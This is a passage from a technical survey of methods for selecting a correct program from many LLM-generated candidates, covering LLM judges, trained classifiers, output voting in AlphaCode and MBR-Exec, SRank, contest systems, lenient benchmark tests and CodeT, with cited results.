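Scoring programs one at a time worked worse than comparing them in pairs. When ten of the judges gave each program a mark from 1 to 5, about half the pairs tied. Comparing programs directly avoids most ties but takes many more requests. A pool of eight contains 28 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 requests, and a pool of 50 takes 2,450. Comparing each pair in only one order is risky because Jiang and colleagues found that swapping the programs could change a judge's accuracy by up to 14%.

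Choosing from a pool is also harder than choosing from a pair, because the judge has to prefer a correct program to every wrong one. Jiang and colleagues drew five programs per problem and counted a success only when the judge did so. The highest success rate of any judge was 81.9% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.3% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models may make subtler mistakes, which would make judging hardest on programs from the models that people most want to use.

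#### Correct programs that judges reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models over 700 tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models saw one program at a time and answered yes or no. On HumanEval, GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each rejected 26.2% of the correct programs and accepted 2.4% of the buggy ones. On MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs and Claude rejected 58.5%.

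GPT-4o rejected far more correct programs when it also had to explain each rejection and supply a fix, turning down 73.2% of those on HumanEval and 87.9% on MBPP. Claude's rejection rate for correct HumanEval programs rose only to 36.0%. Asking for a fix probably encourages some models to find a fault, whether or not one exists. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given for 4,190 mistaken rejections. In 48.2% of them, the judge claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it, and in 14.1% it added a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style and speed were rare.

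Some of the MBPP rejections may be due to unclear task descriptions. The descriptions are short, and Zhang and colleagues added an example test to their prompts for the original version of MBPP to make the tasks more specific. A judge that applies stricter requirements than the benchmark does can reject a program that the benchmark counts as correct.

#### Wrong programs that look right

Most of Jin and Chen's buggy HumanEval programs were correct solutions with a small fault inserted, so the low acceptance rate for them may not carry over to a pool, which contains mistakes that a model made by itself. These seem harder to spot. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge programs written by the same models or by human programmers. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall, but it accepted 50%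 of the wrong Java methods and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones.

This difference can determine whether a judge is useful. If one program in ten is correct, a program accepted by a judge with GPT-4o's error rates on the inserted HumanEval bugs has a 77% chance of being correct. With GPT-4-turbo's error rates on Java, the chance is 14%, barely better than the 10% from picking at random. The models and tasks also differ, so the type of bug may not explain the whole gap.

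Crupi and colleagues' results also suggest that Jin and Chen's rejection rates overstate how often models reject correct model-written code. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java methods, all of which passed their tests, compared with 28% of correct methods overall. Jin and Chen's correct programs were reference solutions from the benchmarks, so models may also have rejected these more often than they would correct model-written code.

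Superficial changes can also mislead a judge. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that, in five programming languages, longer variable names or comments asserting that the code is correct made judges more likely to accept wrong programs. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. However, in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, removing comments lowered judges' average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%, while showing them the programmer model's whole response, including its explanation, raised it to 71.4%.

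#### Preference for a model's own programs

A judge may also favour its own code. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own programs for MBPP+ tasks with programs by seven other models. When only the other model's program was correct, the judges still preferred their own 40% to 68% of the time. These rates are high, given that the judges could also declare a tie.

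Reasoning before answering greatly reduced this error. Qwen2.5-32B preferred its own wrong program in 50.2% of these cases when it answered at once and in 30.1% when it reasoned step by step first. A version trained to write long reasoning traces did so in 5.4%, but this comparison is less direct because that version wrote its own set of programs.

A judge can prefer its own wrong answer because it favors its own work or because it does not understand the task. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge liked that answer just as much, authorship did not explain the preference. After this correction, about half of the earlier findings they re-examined were no longer statistically significant, though some self-preference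 remained. Their nine datasets covered mathematics, general knowledge and writing as well as code. Crupi and colleagues found only a negligible preference for a model's own programs.

When the same model writes all the candidates and judges them, authorship cannot favour one over another, but the model may still prefer programs that share its misunderstanding of the task. If it overlooked the word "distinct" when it wrote C, D and E, it may overlook it again when it reads them. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models that wrote more correct programs were also better judges on MBPP+, with a correlation of 0.90. Judging is therefore least reliable when the model rarely solves the task, which is also when choosing well matters most.

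#### Stronger judges in 2026

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has more recent measurements on 900 programs for 39 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad's 2026 contests. Five models and five human competitors wrote the programs. A third of the programs are correct, so a judge that rejected everything would be right about 67% of the time.

The strongest models can now judge programs usefully from the problem and source code alone, even on difficult contest code. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 94.8% on the easier problems and 82.4% on the harder ones, where the best judge scored 90.8%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 60.7% and 66.9%, no better than rejecting every program.

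Reading can catch errors that tests miss. Deng and colleagues also used 1,046 wrong programs that had passed another contest site's standard tests before a user found an input that made them fail. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 75.7% of these. Since the set has no correct programs, rejecting everything would have scored 100%. But the judge also had to write code that generates a failing input, and the generated input caused a failure for 67.1% of the programs. Most of the rejections therefore seem to be based on real bugs.

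### Classifiers trained on test results

Running programs in advance can produce training data for a model that later judges other programs without running them. Inala and colleagues sampled 100 programs for each training task in APPS and ran them on the task's tests. They then trained CodeBERT, a small model for reading code, to predict the results from the task description and the program. The trained model estimates the probability that each new candidate is correct, and the candidate with the highest probability is selected.

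The simplest classifier is trained on only two labels, correct and wrong. Inala and colleagues found that more detailed labels gave better rankings, and called the resulting models fault-aware. The label for a crash gives its type, such as an undefined variable or an index outside the list, and one version also learns which line caused it. If the program runs but gives a wrong answer, the label describes the mismatch, such as a string where the answer should be a number. These labels contain more information about a failure than "wrong" does, and they require no extra work because the test run produces them anyway.

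The classifier's gains varied widely. On the APPS validation tasks, it raised an early Codex model's accuracy from 26% for a single sample to 39.6%. Inala and colleagues had picked these tasks so that every pool of 100 programs contained a correct one, so the classifier recovered about 18% of the available improvement. On the APPS test set, where the pools contained a correct program for 24.1% of tasks, accuracy rose only from 3.8% to 4.5%, about 3% of the available improvement. Without further training, the classifier raised accuracy from 26% to 32% on HumanEval and from 36% to 42% on MBPP.

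On the APPS test set, the classifier was much better at avoiding crashes than at finding correct programs. The share of chosen programs that ran without an error rose from 59.6% to 73.4%. An undefined variable is easier to spot in a program's text than a wrong algorithm. CodeBERT also reads at most 512 tokens, so it could miss part of a long task or program. The classifier's training data had 5 to 40 times as many wrong programs as correct ones.

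CodeScore, a later method, trains a model to predict the share of tests that a program passes. It can also take a reference solution as input, which helps when grading a benchmark but not when choosing a program for a new task. Researchers have since trained verifiers that judge fixes to whole software repositories without running the code.

General reward models have not done well at this task. They learn to score responses from examples of preferred answers, which apparently doesn't prepare them well to judge whether code works. Deng and colleagues list published results for one such model on pools of programs from Qwen3-30B. On LiveCodeBench, a random choice was correct 66.2% of the time, and the reward model raised this to 67.1% with eight candidates and 68.0% with 64. On OJBench, a harder contest benchmark, with 64 candidates from a larger Qwen3 model, accuracy fell from 37.1% with a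 random choice to 34.9% with the reward model.

### Agreement between the texts of candidates

The cheapest alternative to another model call is to compare the programs as text. Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, choose the program that shares the most tokens with the others. The method needs no training, token probabilities or execution. For M programs, the score of program i is

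$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\text{number of distinct tokens in both }i\text{ and }j}{\text{number of distinct tokens in the pool}}$$

Jain and colleagues illustrate the idea with a task to remove from one string every character that appears in another. The first of three samples removes the right characters but returns a list. The second returns a string but removes nothing. The third does both things correctly:

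```python
return [char for char in string if char not in second_string]
return ''.join([char for char in string])
return ''.join([char for char in string if char not in second_string])
```

Ignoring punctuation, the first and second programs share 5 distinct words, the first and third share 8, and the second and third share 6. Their average overlaps with the other two programs are 6.5, 5.5 and 7, so the third program is selected. Neither of the others is equivalent to it, but each of its two important features also appears in one of them. Voting on outputs would produce no majority, since all three programs return different results on most inputs.

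Jain and colleagues consider an idealised case in which a correct program must have several properties, and the most common choice in the pool is right for each one. They prove that if a program has all the right properties, it will have the highest average agreement with the others. Agreement here means sharing those properties, and shared tokens are only a rough measure of that. Changing `<` to `<=` may make a program wrong even though it alters only one token, while renaming every variable alters many tokens without affecting what the program does.

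The score also favours programs with many distinct tokens, since they have more chances to match. Jain and colleagues kept this bias to counter repetitive programs. If token probabilities are available, their method can give less weight to tokens the model was unsure of. They report strong gains on code generation from the basic method, and much better results from the version with probabilities than from ranking by mean log-probability alone.

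The same formula describes output voting if two programs count as similar only when they return the same results on every test input. Both methods rely on the common choice being right, which is a weakness. In the invented pool, C, D and E would probably get high text scores because they share an approach, while the two correct programs have little code in common and would add less to each other's scores.

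## Filtering with supplied tests and voting on outputs

Running the candidates shows which of them behave alike, however differently they are written, and which of them get a known example wrong. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Run every candidate in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with limits on time and memory.
2. Discard the programs that do not compile, crash or exceed a limit.
3. Discard the programs that give a wrong output on a supplied test.
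4. Run the survivors on further inputs. Nobody has to know the right outputs for these.
5. Group the programs that return the same outputs on every input.
6. Return a program from the largest group.

The first three steps are filtering, and the last three are output voting. A user without supplied tests can skip step 3, and a user with very thorough tests may not need to vote.

Without a time limit, one program with an endless loop would hold up the whole procedure. In contests, time and memory limits are also part of the task. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) includes a contest problem that allows 2 seconds and 256 megabytes, so a program that uses a correct method can still fail because it is too slow.

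Step 5 needs a rule for when two outputs are equal. Li and colleagues treat decimal numbers as equal if they differ by less than 0.00001, and they ignore capitalization and spacing. Tasks with several right answers are harder to handle, and they estimate that about a quarter of their validation problems are of this kind. In one, a program must find two numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide a given prime. For 17, the pairs (2, 4) and (2, 16) are both correct. Two correct programs can therefore print different pairs and be put in different groups, and a correct program can fail a supplied test that lists only one pair. In their contest trials, Li and colleagues replaced the example outputs of such problems with the answer that most human solutions gave. They acknowledge that this gave their system a slight advantage, and it affected about five of the problems the system solved.

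### The invented pool after filtering

The supplied test for the invented pool expects 2 for the input `[3, 1, 2]`. F returns 3 and G crashes, so filtering leaves A, B, C, D, E and H. A random choice would now be correct a third of the time instead of a quarter. On the other three inputs, the survivors form four groups:

| Group | `[5, 5, 4]` | `[-1, -2]` | `[7]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | −2 | None |
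| D and E | 5 | −2 | None |
| C | 5 | −2 | error |
| H | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The vote is a tie between A and B, which are correct, and D and E, which are wrong. The result depends on the inputs. Without `[7]`, C would join D and E, and the wrong group would win by three to two. Without `[5, 5, 4]`, A, B, D and E would form a group of four, half of it wrong. Adding inputs can't break the tie, because A and B are both correct and D and E behave identically. Sampling more programs could break it, and the winner would then usually be whichever behaviour the model produces more often.

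### AlphaCode

AlphaCode, the DeepMind system that Li and colleagues describe, filtered and grouped programs on a very large scale. Its designers entered it in programming contests, which penalise wrong submissions, so they limited it to ten per problem. Its largest model had 41 billion parameters, and the system generated up to a million programs for each problem, half in Python and half in C++. To vary the programs further, the designers put randomly chosen topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompts.

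The supplied tests were the examples in the problem statement, fewer than two per problem on average. Even so, they removed about 99% of the samples. For the 41-billion-parameter model, 0.73% of samples passed on average, or about 7,300 out of a million, though the number varied widely between problems. On roughly 10% of problems, no sample passed.

Thousands of surviving programs are still far too many for ten submissions, and many of them do the same thing with different code. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model to write test inputs. They gave it the same architecture as the main models and trained it on problem descriptions paired with their test inputs. Some of its inputs broke the rules in the description. Such an input can still separate programs that work differently, but it can also split a group of correct programs, since the task doesn't define what they should do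 with it. The system ran at most 8,192 surviving programs on 50 generated inputs, and raising either number didn't improve results further.

Finally, the system submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. If there were fewer than ten groups, it returned to the largest and submitted another program from it. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, perhaps because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can fail in many different ways. With ten submissions, the correct group only has to be among the ten largest, which is easier than choosing a single correct program.

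The table gives the percentage of problems that the 41-billion-parameter model solved in ten submissions. "Filtering only" means the system chose at random among the programs that passed the examples.

| Samples per problem | Validation, filtering only | Validation, with groups | Test, filtering only | Test, with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9 | 21.0 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| 10,000 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 23.2 | 25.4 |
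| 100,000 | 28.2 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 29.6 |

At 100,000 samples, grouping added 3.6 percentage points on the validation problems and 1.9 on the test problems. The sets have 117 and 165 problems, so grouping solved about four more problems in the first and three more in the second. The test figure is more reliable because Li and colleagues chose the grouping settings on the validation set. On that set, grouping helped about as much as drawing ten times as many samples, since the model without grouping needed a million samples to reach 31.8%.

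Li and colleagues found firmer evidence with a smaller model of about a billion parameters, which they trained several times. With a million samples, grouping raised its solve rate from 24.2% to 28.4%, and the 95% confidence intervals (23.1 to 24.4 and 27.5 to 29.3) do not overlap. With only 1,000 samples, grouping made no difference. If 1% of 1,000 samples pass the examples, about ten programs remain, and the system can submit them all.

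### The remaining distance to the oracle

Without filtering, AlphaCode's solve rate stayed flat as the pool grew, because ten random programs from a million are no better than ten from a thousand. Filtering and grouping made the extra samples useful, but Li and colleagues still describe a large gap between their results and the solve rate with unlimited submissions. The gap also appeared in ten simulated contests on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions. AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average with ten submissions per problem and in the top 48.8% with no limit, despite the penalties for wrong submissions. Without the limit, it used an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, so some of the pools contained correct programs that the first ten choices had missed.

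The clearest figures for choosing a single program are older results for Codex on APPS, which Li and colleagues reprint beside their own. Each pool has 1,000 programs, and the supplied tests are the examples in the task description. All values are percentages of tasks.

| APPS difficulty | One sample, no filtering | One program that passes the examples | Any of the 1,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
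| Introductory | 4.14 | 22.78 | 25.02 |
| Interview | 0.14 | 2.64 | 3.70 |
| Competition | 0.02 | 3.04 | 3.23 |

On these figures, filtering alone recovered 89%, 70% and 94% of the available improvement. Ranking by mean log-probability recovered between 17% and 27% for Codex-S on HumanEval, though that is a different benchmark with smaller pools. The APPS figures probably overstate the benefit of filtering, because the hidden tests in APPS accept many wrong programs, and a wrong program that passes the examples may also pass weak hidden tests.

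### MBR-Exec

Voting can also work without any expected outputs. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, wanted to return one program per task and ran the candidates only to see which of them agreed. Their method, MBR-Exec, adapts minimum Bayes risk decoding, which researchers had used in machine translation. Instead of the most probable output, it chooses the one with the lowest expected error, treating the model's own probabilities as the chances that each possible output is the right one. For a task x and possible programs p and q, the choice is

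$$\hat p=\arg\min_{p}\sum_{q}\ell(p,q)\,P(q\mid x)$$

where ℓ(p, q) is the loss, a measure of how badly p does if q is right. Nobody can add this up over every possible program, but a pool of samples can stand in for it. The model draws probable programs more often, so a plain sum over the pool already gives them more weight:

$$\hat p=\arg\min_{p\in\text{pool}}\ \sum_{q\in\text{pool}}\ell(p,q),\qquad \ell(p,q)=\max_{t\in T}\mathbf 1[p(t)\neq q(t)]$$

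Here T is the set of test inputs, and the bold 1 equals 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they match. The loss is therefore 0 only if the programs agree on every input. A program that fails on an input counts as different from all the others, including others that fail.

In a pool of N programs, a program whose group has g members disagrees with the other N − g, so its total loss is N − g. The largest group has the lowest loss, so this method is the same as output voting. Among the six survivors of the invented pool, A, B, D and E each have a loss of 4, and C and H each have a loss of 5. Shi and colleagues break ties by taking the program with the highest sum log-probability, which would select the wrong program D here.

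Shi and colleagues tested the method on an early Codex model with 25 programs per task, a 10-second time limit and, in most experiments, a single test input. On Spider, the database benchmark, it was correct on 63.6% of tasks, while single samples averaged 48.5% and greedy decoding 50.8%. On MBPP it reached 58.2%. On both benchmarks it beat ranking by the sum, ranking by the mean, and a vote based on text similarity. On NL2Bash, they compared the commands only as text, so that result provides little evidence about running code.

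The MBPP evaluation somewhat favored the method because the input used for voting came from the same three benchmark tests that later decided whether the chosen program was correct. The voting never used the expected outputs, but a user who has to make up an input may pick a less revealing one. Two or three inputs gave clearly better results than one, with no significant difference between two and three.

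Part of the benefit of execution comes from removing programs that crash. Shi and colleagues found that this step alone substantially improved the rankings that otherwise ignored execution. In the HumanEval experiment by Zhang and colleagues, it also improved the results of choosing a program at random.

Varying the prompt can also produce different programs to vote on. Shi and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and took one program from each of 25 prompts with different worked examples. Voting then reached 56.0% on MBPP and 62.1% on Spider, only about 2 points below the results at temperature 0.3. This approach is useful for models that no longer accept a temperature setting.

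### What the size of a group measures

Running the programs in a vote does not tell anyone which output is right. It only shows which programs are equivalent, at least on the inputs tried. The size of a group therefore depends on how often the model writes programs that behave in that way. If P(p) is the probability of writing the exact text p, the probability of a behaviour b is

$$P(b)=\sum_{p\ \text{behaves as}\ b}P(p)$$

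Each new sample falls into the group for b with probability P(b), so the group's share of the pool is an estimate of P(b). Output voting therefore also uses the model's confidence, summed over all the different wordings of the same program. Shi and colleagues based MBR-Exec on this reasoning, supposing that a code model spreads its probability over many equivalent programs.

Voting therefore works in the earlier example, where the model's most probable text is wrong but 70% of its programs are correct. In a pool of 100, about 70 programs will behave correctly and about 30 will share the mistake, so the vote is almost certain to be right.

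Counting the samples in a group also works better than adding up the recorded probabilities of their texts. In the invented pool, the texts of D and E have a combined probability of about 0.09%, yet they make up a quarter of the pool. The sum leaves out equivalent wordings that the model didn't happen to write, while the count can be used to estimate the total probability of all equivalent wordings.

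Small pools make the estimate noisy. Suppose each program has a 40% chance of behaving correctly and a 30% chance of making the most common mistake. In a pool of ten, the correct group leads by one program on average, but the standard deviation of that lead is 2.6, so the mistake often wins. In a pool of 1,000, the average lead is 100 programs and the standard deviation is 26. If the two probabilities are swapped, the larger pool makes the wrong choice almost certain, because more samples make the vote more likely to select the model's most common behaviour, whether or not it is correct.

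Supplied tests add information from outside the model. After filtering, the share of the remaining samples that behave a certain way estimates the probability of that behaviour among programs that pass the tests. Suppose 60% of samples share a mistake that makes them fail a supplied test, 25% are correct, and 15% share another mistake but pass. Voting alone would choose a program with the first mistake. Filtering removes those programs, so the correct ones make up 25 of every 40 that remain and win the vote.

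These probabilities also depend on the sampling method. At temperature 0 with a fixed prompt, the vote is always unanimous, even when the model gives other programs substantial probability. AlphaCode sampled programs in two languages and with many different tags, so its groups reflected that mixture.

The same account applies to outputs other than programs. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that several methods of choosing among a language model's outputs are special cases of minimum Bayes risk decoding, though their inventors did not present them that way.

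### SRank and overlap between groups

Strict voting treats two groups as completely different even if they disagree on only one input out of fifty. SRank, a method that To, Nguyen and Bui (2023) introduced in *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation*, gives credit for partial agreement. For M test inputs, the overlap between groups i and j is the share of inputs on which their outputs match:

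$$I_{ij}=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[o_{ik}=o_{jk}]$$

where o with the subscript ik is the output of group i on input k. Each group then receives the score

$$R_i=\sum_j I_{ij}V_j$$

in which V is some measure of a group's quality, such as its size. The method returns a program from the group with the highest score.

When V is the size of the group, this score is again a form of minimum Bayes risk. Shi and colleagues had tried a softer loss for MBR-Exec, equal to the share of inputs on which two programs disagree. The overlap between two programs is 1 minus that loss, so R for a program's group equals the number of programs in the pool minus that program's total soft loss. The two methods therefore rank the programs identically, apart from differences in how they treat crashes.

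In the invented pool, the group of A and B scores 2 for itself, 2 × 2/3 for its overlap with D and E, and 1/3 each for C and H, which makes 4. The group of D and E scores 2 for itself, 2 × 2/3 for A and B, 2/3 for C, and nothing for H, which also makes 4. C adds more to the wrong group, D and E, because it contains the same mistake. Counting partial agreement helps if most wrong programs produce nearly the same outputs as the correct one, but hurts if their outputs are closer to those of a program with a common error.

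To et al. sampled 100 programs per task from six models. The table shows the percentage accuracy of choosing a program at random, choosing from the largest group, and choosing by group size combined with overlap. The MBPP results use the cleaned-up version of that benchmark.

| Model | HumanEval, random | HumanEval, size | HumanEval, size and overlap | MBPP, random | MBPP, size | MBPP, size and overlap |
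|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder 34B | 59.9 | 72.2 | 73.8 | 54.4 | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| WizardCoder 15B | 45.2 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 45.7 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| CodeGen2.5-Instruct | 26.7 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 34.6 | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| StarCoder | 32.6 | 48.6 | 53.1 | 39.3 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| Codex002 | 37.1 | 59.4 | 65.8 | 47.5 | 64.2 | 66.5 |
| CodeGen 16B | 22.8 | 40.5 | 42.5 | 31.5 | 53.0 | 53.1 |

Voting accounted for most of the improvement, adding between 10 and 29 points. Overlap added another 2 to 6 points on HumanEval but averaged less than half a point on MBPP, where it made one model worse. The full version of SRank also counts how many model-written tests each group passes, and usually did even better.

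Shi and colleagues saw no significant difference between the strict and the soft loss, probably because they had at most three inputs per task. The benefit of overlap grew as To and colleagues added inputs, and they recommend at least 30. With many inputs, small differences split the pool into more and smaller groups, so counting partial agreement can help more.

Both methods assume that wrong programs rarely agree with one another. On HumanEval, To and colleagues found that the chance of drawing two wrong programs that agreed on more than 70% of inputs was around 3%. But this is an average, which would hardly change if most samples shared the same mistake on a few tasks.

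### Contest systems after AlphaCode

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes much the same procedure with a stronger model, Gemini Pro. Filtering removed about 95% of up to a million samples per problem, leaving an average of 50,000. The system kept the ten largest groups, and a second Gemini model, trained to estimate whether a program is correct, picked one program from each. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 contest problems within ten attempts, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. The better generator probably accounts for much of the improvement, since AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's results with a million.

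Later systems relied less on group size. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a reasoning model that entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. Contestants may submit 50 programs per problem and earn points for solving parts of it, called subtasks. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. It also wrote programs to generate random inputs and others to check whether those inputs obeyed the problem's rules. It kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, then grouped the candidate programs by their outputs on 256 such inputs. Each candidate's score combined a learned estimate of quality with penalties for failing supplied tests and for errors on the generated inputs. The system ranked the groups by their members' average score.

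On Codeforces problems, filtering by the supplied tests accounted for 285 of the 407 rating points gained through selection. The model's rating was 1807 with no selection, 2092 after filtering, and 2214 with the complete procedure.

At the olympiad, the full procedure scored 213 points out of 600. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156, and 10,000 submissions per problem scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. If the last figure is treated as the oracle's score, the procedure achieved about 28% of the possible improvement over random submission.

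OpenAI then tried its next model, o3, on the same problems without grouping the programs. It drew 1,024 programs per problem, submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation, and scored 395.64. While reasoning, o3 often ran its own tests. When an answer was hard to check, it wrote a second program that was simple but slow and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. Code was therefore now run within each attempt instead of by a procedure outside the model. Since o3 was also a much stronger model, the comparison does not show that grouping its programs would not have helped.

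*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against choosing by group size. The team used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to generate 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 olympiad. They grouped the programs by their outputs on 100 generated inputs, removed groups with empty outputs, and compared several ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem. The maximum score is again 600.

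| How to choose the submissions | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 300.10 |
| Longest reasoning first | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Groups whose outputs have the most votes, counted input by input | 314.22 |
| Tournament between groups | 446.75 |

In the tournament, the model compared one program from each of two groups and picked the better one, and each group took part in ten such comparisons. The tournament's score would have earned a gold medal. Choosing by group size did no better than chance, although it had gained 10 points or more on HumanEval and MBPP. Counting votes input by input, which resembles SRank's overlap, helped only a little. Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise, but the tournament's lead is too large to be noise.

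Samadi and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems, since the most common behaviour among a model's programs is usually wrong when the model rarely writes a correct one. Grouping was still useful because it reduced thousands of programs to a list short enough for the model to compare. More test inputs made the groups purer but also smaller, which left more of them to rank. For 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the 50 top-ranked groups. Even so, the gap between the submitted score and the score with unlimited submissions widened as the pool of programs grew.

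### Wrong programs that pass benchmark tests

All of these accuracy figures depend on hidden tests, and many wrong programs passed the tests of 2021 and 2022. For each benchmark, Li and colleagues hand-checked one passing program for each of 50 problems that their billion-parameter model had apparently solved.

| Benchmark | Average tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
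| APPS | 21.0 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 4% |

The AlphaCode team built the CodeContests benchmark and added tests to it by making small random changes to existing test inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or swapping two characters. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped validation and test problems that still had too few tests. Of 50 programs that passed the improved tests, two (4%) gave wrong answers and 21 (42%) gave right answers but were too slow for the contest limits, so the tests were still much more lenient than a real contest.

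With only 50 programs per benchmark, the true figure for HumanEval could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. The figure also comes from a weak model that had up to 200 attempts per problem. Extra attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass the tests, and a stronger model's passing programs would more often be correct.

Recent work usually reports the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, which can differ greatly from the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a pool of 1,000 programs contains ten correct ones, and 1% of the wrong programs pass. About ten wrong programs then pass alongside the ten correct ones, so about half of the passing programs are wrong.

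Test suites from 2025 and 2026 are much more thorough, and their makers check them against programs known to be right or wrong. *CodeContests+* (2025) uses 100 correct and 100 incorrect human submissions per problem. *AetherCode* (2025) reports that its tests accept every correct solution its makers collected and reject every incorrect one, though the tests could still miss a mistake that none of those solutions had. *AutoCode* (2025) generates tests with several strategies. The share of wrong programs that pass rose to 1.7% without the exhaustive strategy and to 1.6% without the one for random and extreme inputs.

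Strong models benefit from lenient tests too. In *OJBench* (2025), all the models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored lower as the number of tests grew.

Adding tests cannot let more wrong programs through, because a program has to pass all of them, but it can cause correct programs to be rejected. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured both effects. Adding generated tests cut the average share of wrong solutions that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%, and the number of problems where more than 5% of wrong solutions passed fell from 81 to 27. But on 134 of 257 problems, fewer of the solutions considered correct passed. Some of these solutions may have had bugs that the old tests missed, while others may have failed because the new tests checked for something the task didn't require.

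One way to reduce such false rejections is to check the tests themselves. *CodeHacker* (2026) discards inputs that break the rules of the problem, and it uses a separate checking program for problems with several right answers. Another way is to get the expected outputs from a program proved correct, as *VeriContest* (2026) does for an average of 246 tests per problem. However, a proof only shows that a program meets its formal specification, and the specification can be wrong. One in VeriContest was meant to describe a search that returns positions in a list, or −1 when there is no match, but it also accepted −9 and −8. VeriContest found the error by checking deliberately wrong outputs against the specification.

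## Checking programs with tests that a model wrote

Tasks come with few tests, and output voting favours the model's most common behaviour even when that behaviour is wrong. A model can also write complete tests, each with an input and an expected output. These can cover cases that the task's own examples leave out, but their expected outputs may reflect the same misreading of the task as the programs.

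### How CodeT works

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, used the same model to write the programs and the tests. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes a pool of programs from the function's header and description.
2. A second prompt repeats the header and description, puts `pass` where the function's code would go, adds a comment about checking the function's correctness, and ends with the word `assert`. The model continues with tests such as `assert second_largest([3, 1, 2]) == 2`.
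3. The software runs every program on every test.
4. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. It scores each group and returns a program from the group with the highest score.

For a group S, let S_x be its programs and S_y the tests they pass. The main text of the paper gives the score as

$$f(S)=|S_x|\,|S_y|$$

where the bars mean "the number of". An appendix to the 2023 conference version of *CodeT* adds that the experiments used the square root of the number of programs, so the actual score was √|S_x| × |S_y|. Under the plain product, five programs that pass one test tie with one program that passes five. Chen, Zhang and colleagues thought the single program more likely to be correct, and the square root gives it the higher score.

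Taking the square root of group size can change which group scores highest. One HumanEval task is to remove the vowels from a string. In one pool, 41 programs left in the upper-case vowels and passed 147 tests, while 31 correct programs passed 170. Multiplying group size by tests passed gives the incorrect group the higher score, 6,027 to 5,270. With the square root of group size, the correct group scores higher, by about 947 to 941.

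CodeT assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples from the model, and that two wrong programs rarely pass the same tests by chance.

### The invented pool with written tests

Filtering the invented pool with the supplied test left A and B, which are correct, tied with D and E, which keep duplicates. Suppose a model now writes one test for each of the other three inputs. The table uses the plain product, first with every expected output correct and then with one wrong, 5 for `[5, 5, 4]`.

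| Group | Tests passed, all outputs correct | Score | Tests passed, one output wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| D and E | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Correct tests break the tie in favour of A and B. If one answer is wrong, the two scores swap and the method returns D or E. The square root would not help, because both groups contain two programs.

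A wrong test does less damage if no program gives the answer it expects. If the test expected 6, A, B, D and E would all fail it and pass the other two tests. They would form one group of four, and the method would have an even chance of returning a correct program. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call a test toxic if the reference solution fails it but at least one candidate passes it.

In practice the model writes hundreds of tests, and many repeat the same input. If seven tests expect 4 for `[5, 5, 4]` and three expect 5, programs A and B pass seven of them and D and E pass three. The tests then work as a vote on the right output, so occasional wrong tests don't change the result if the model usually gets the answer right.

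### Results and ablations

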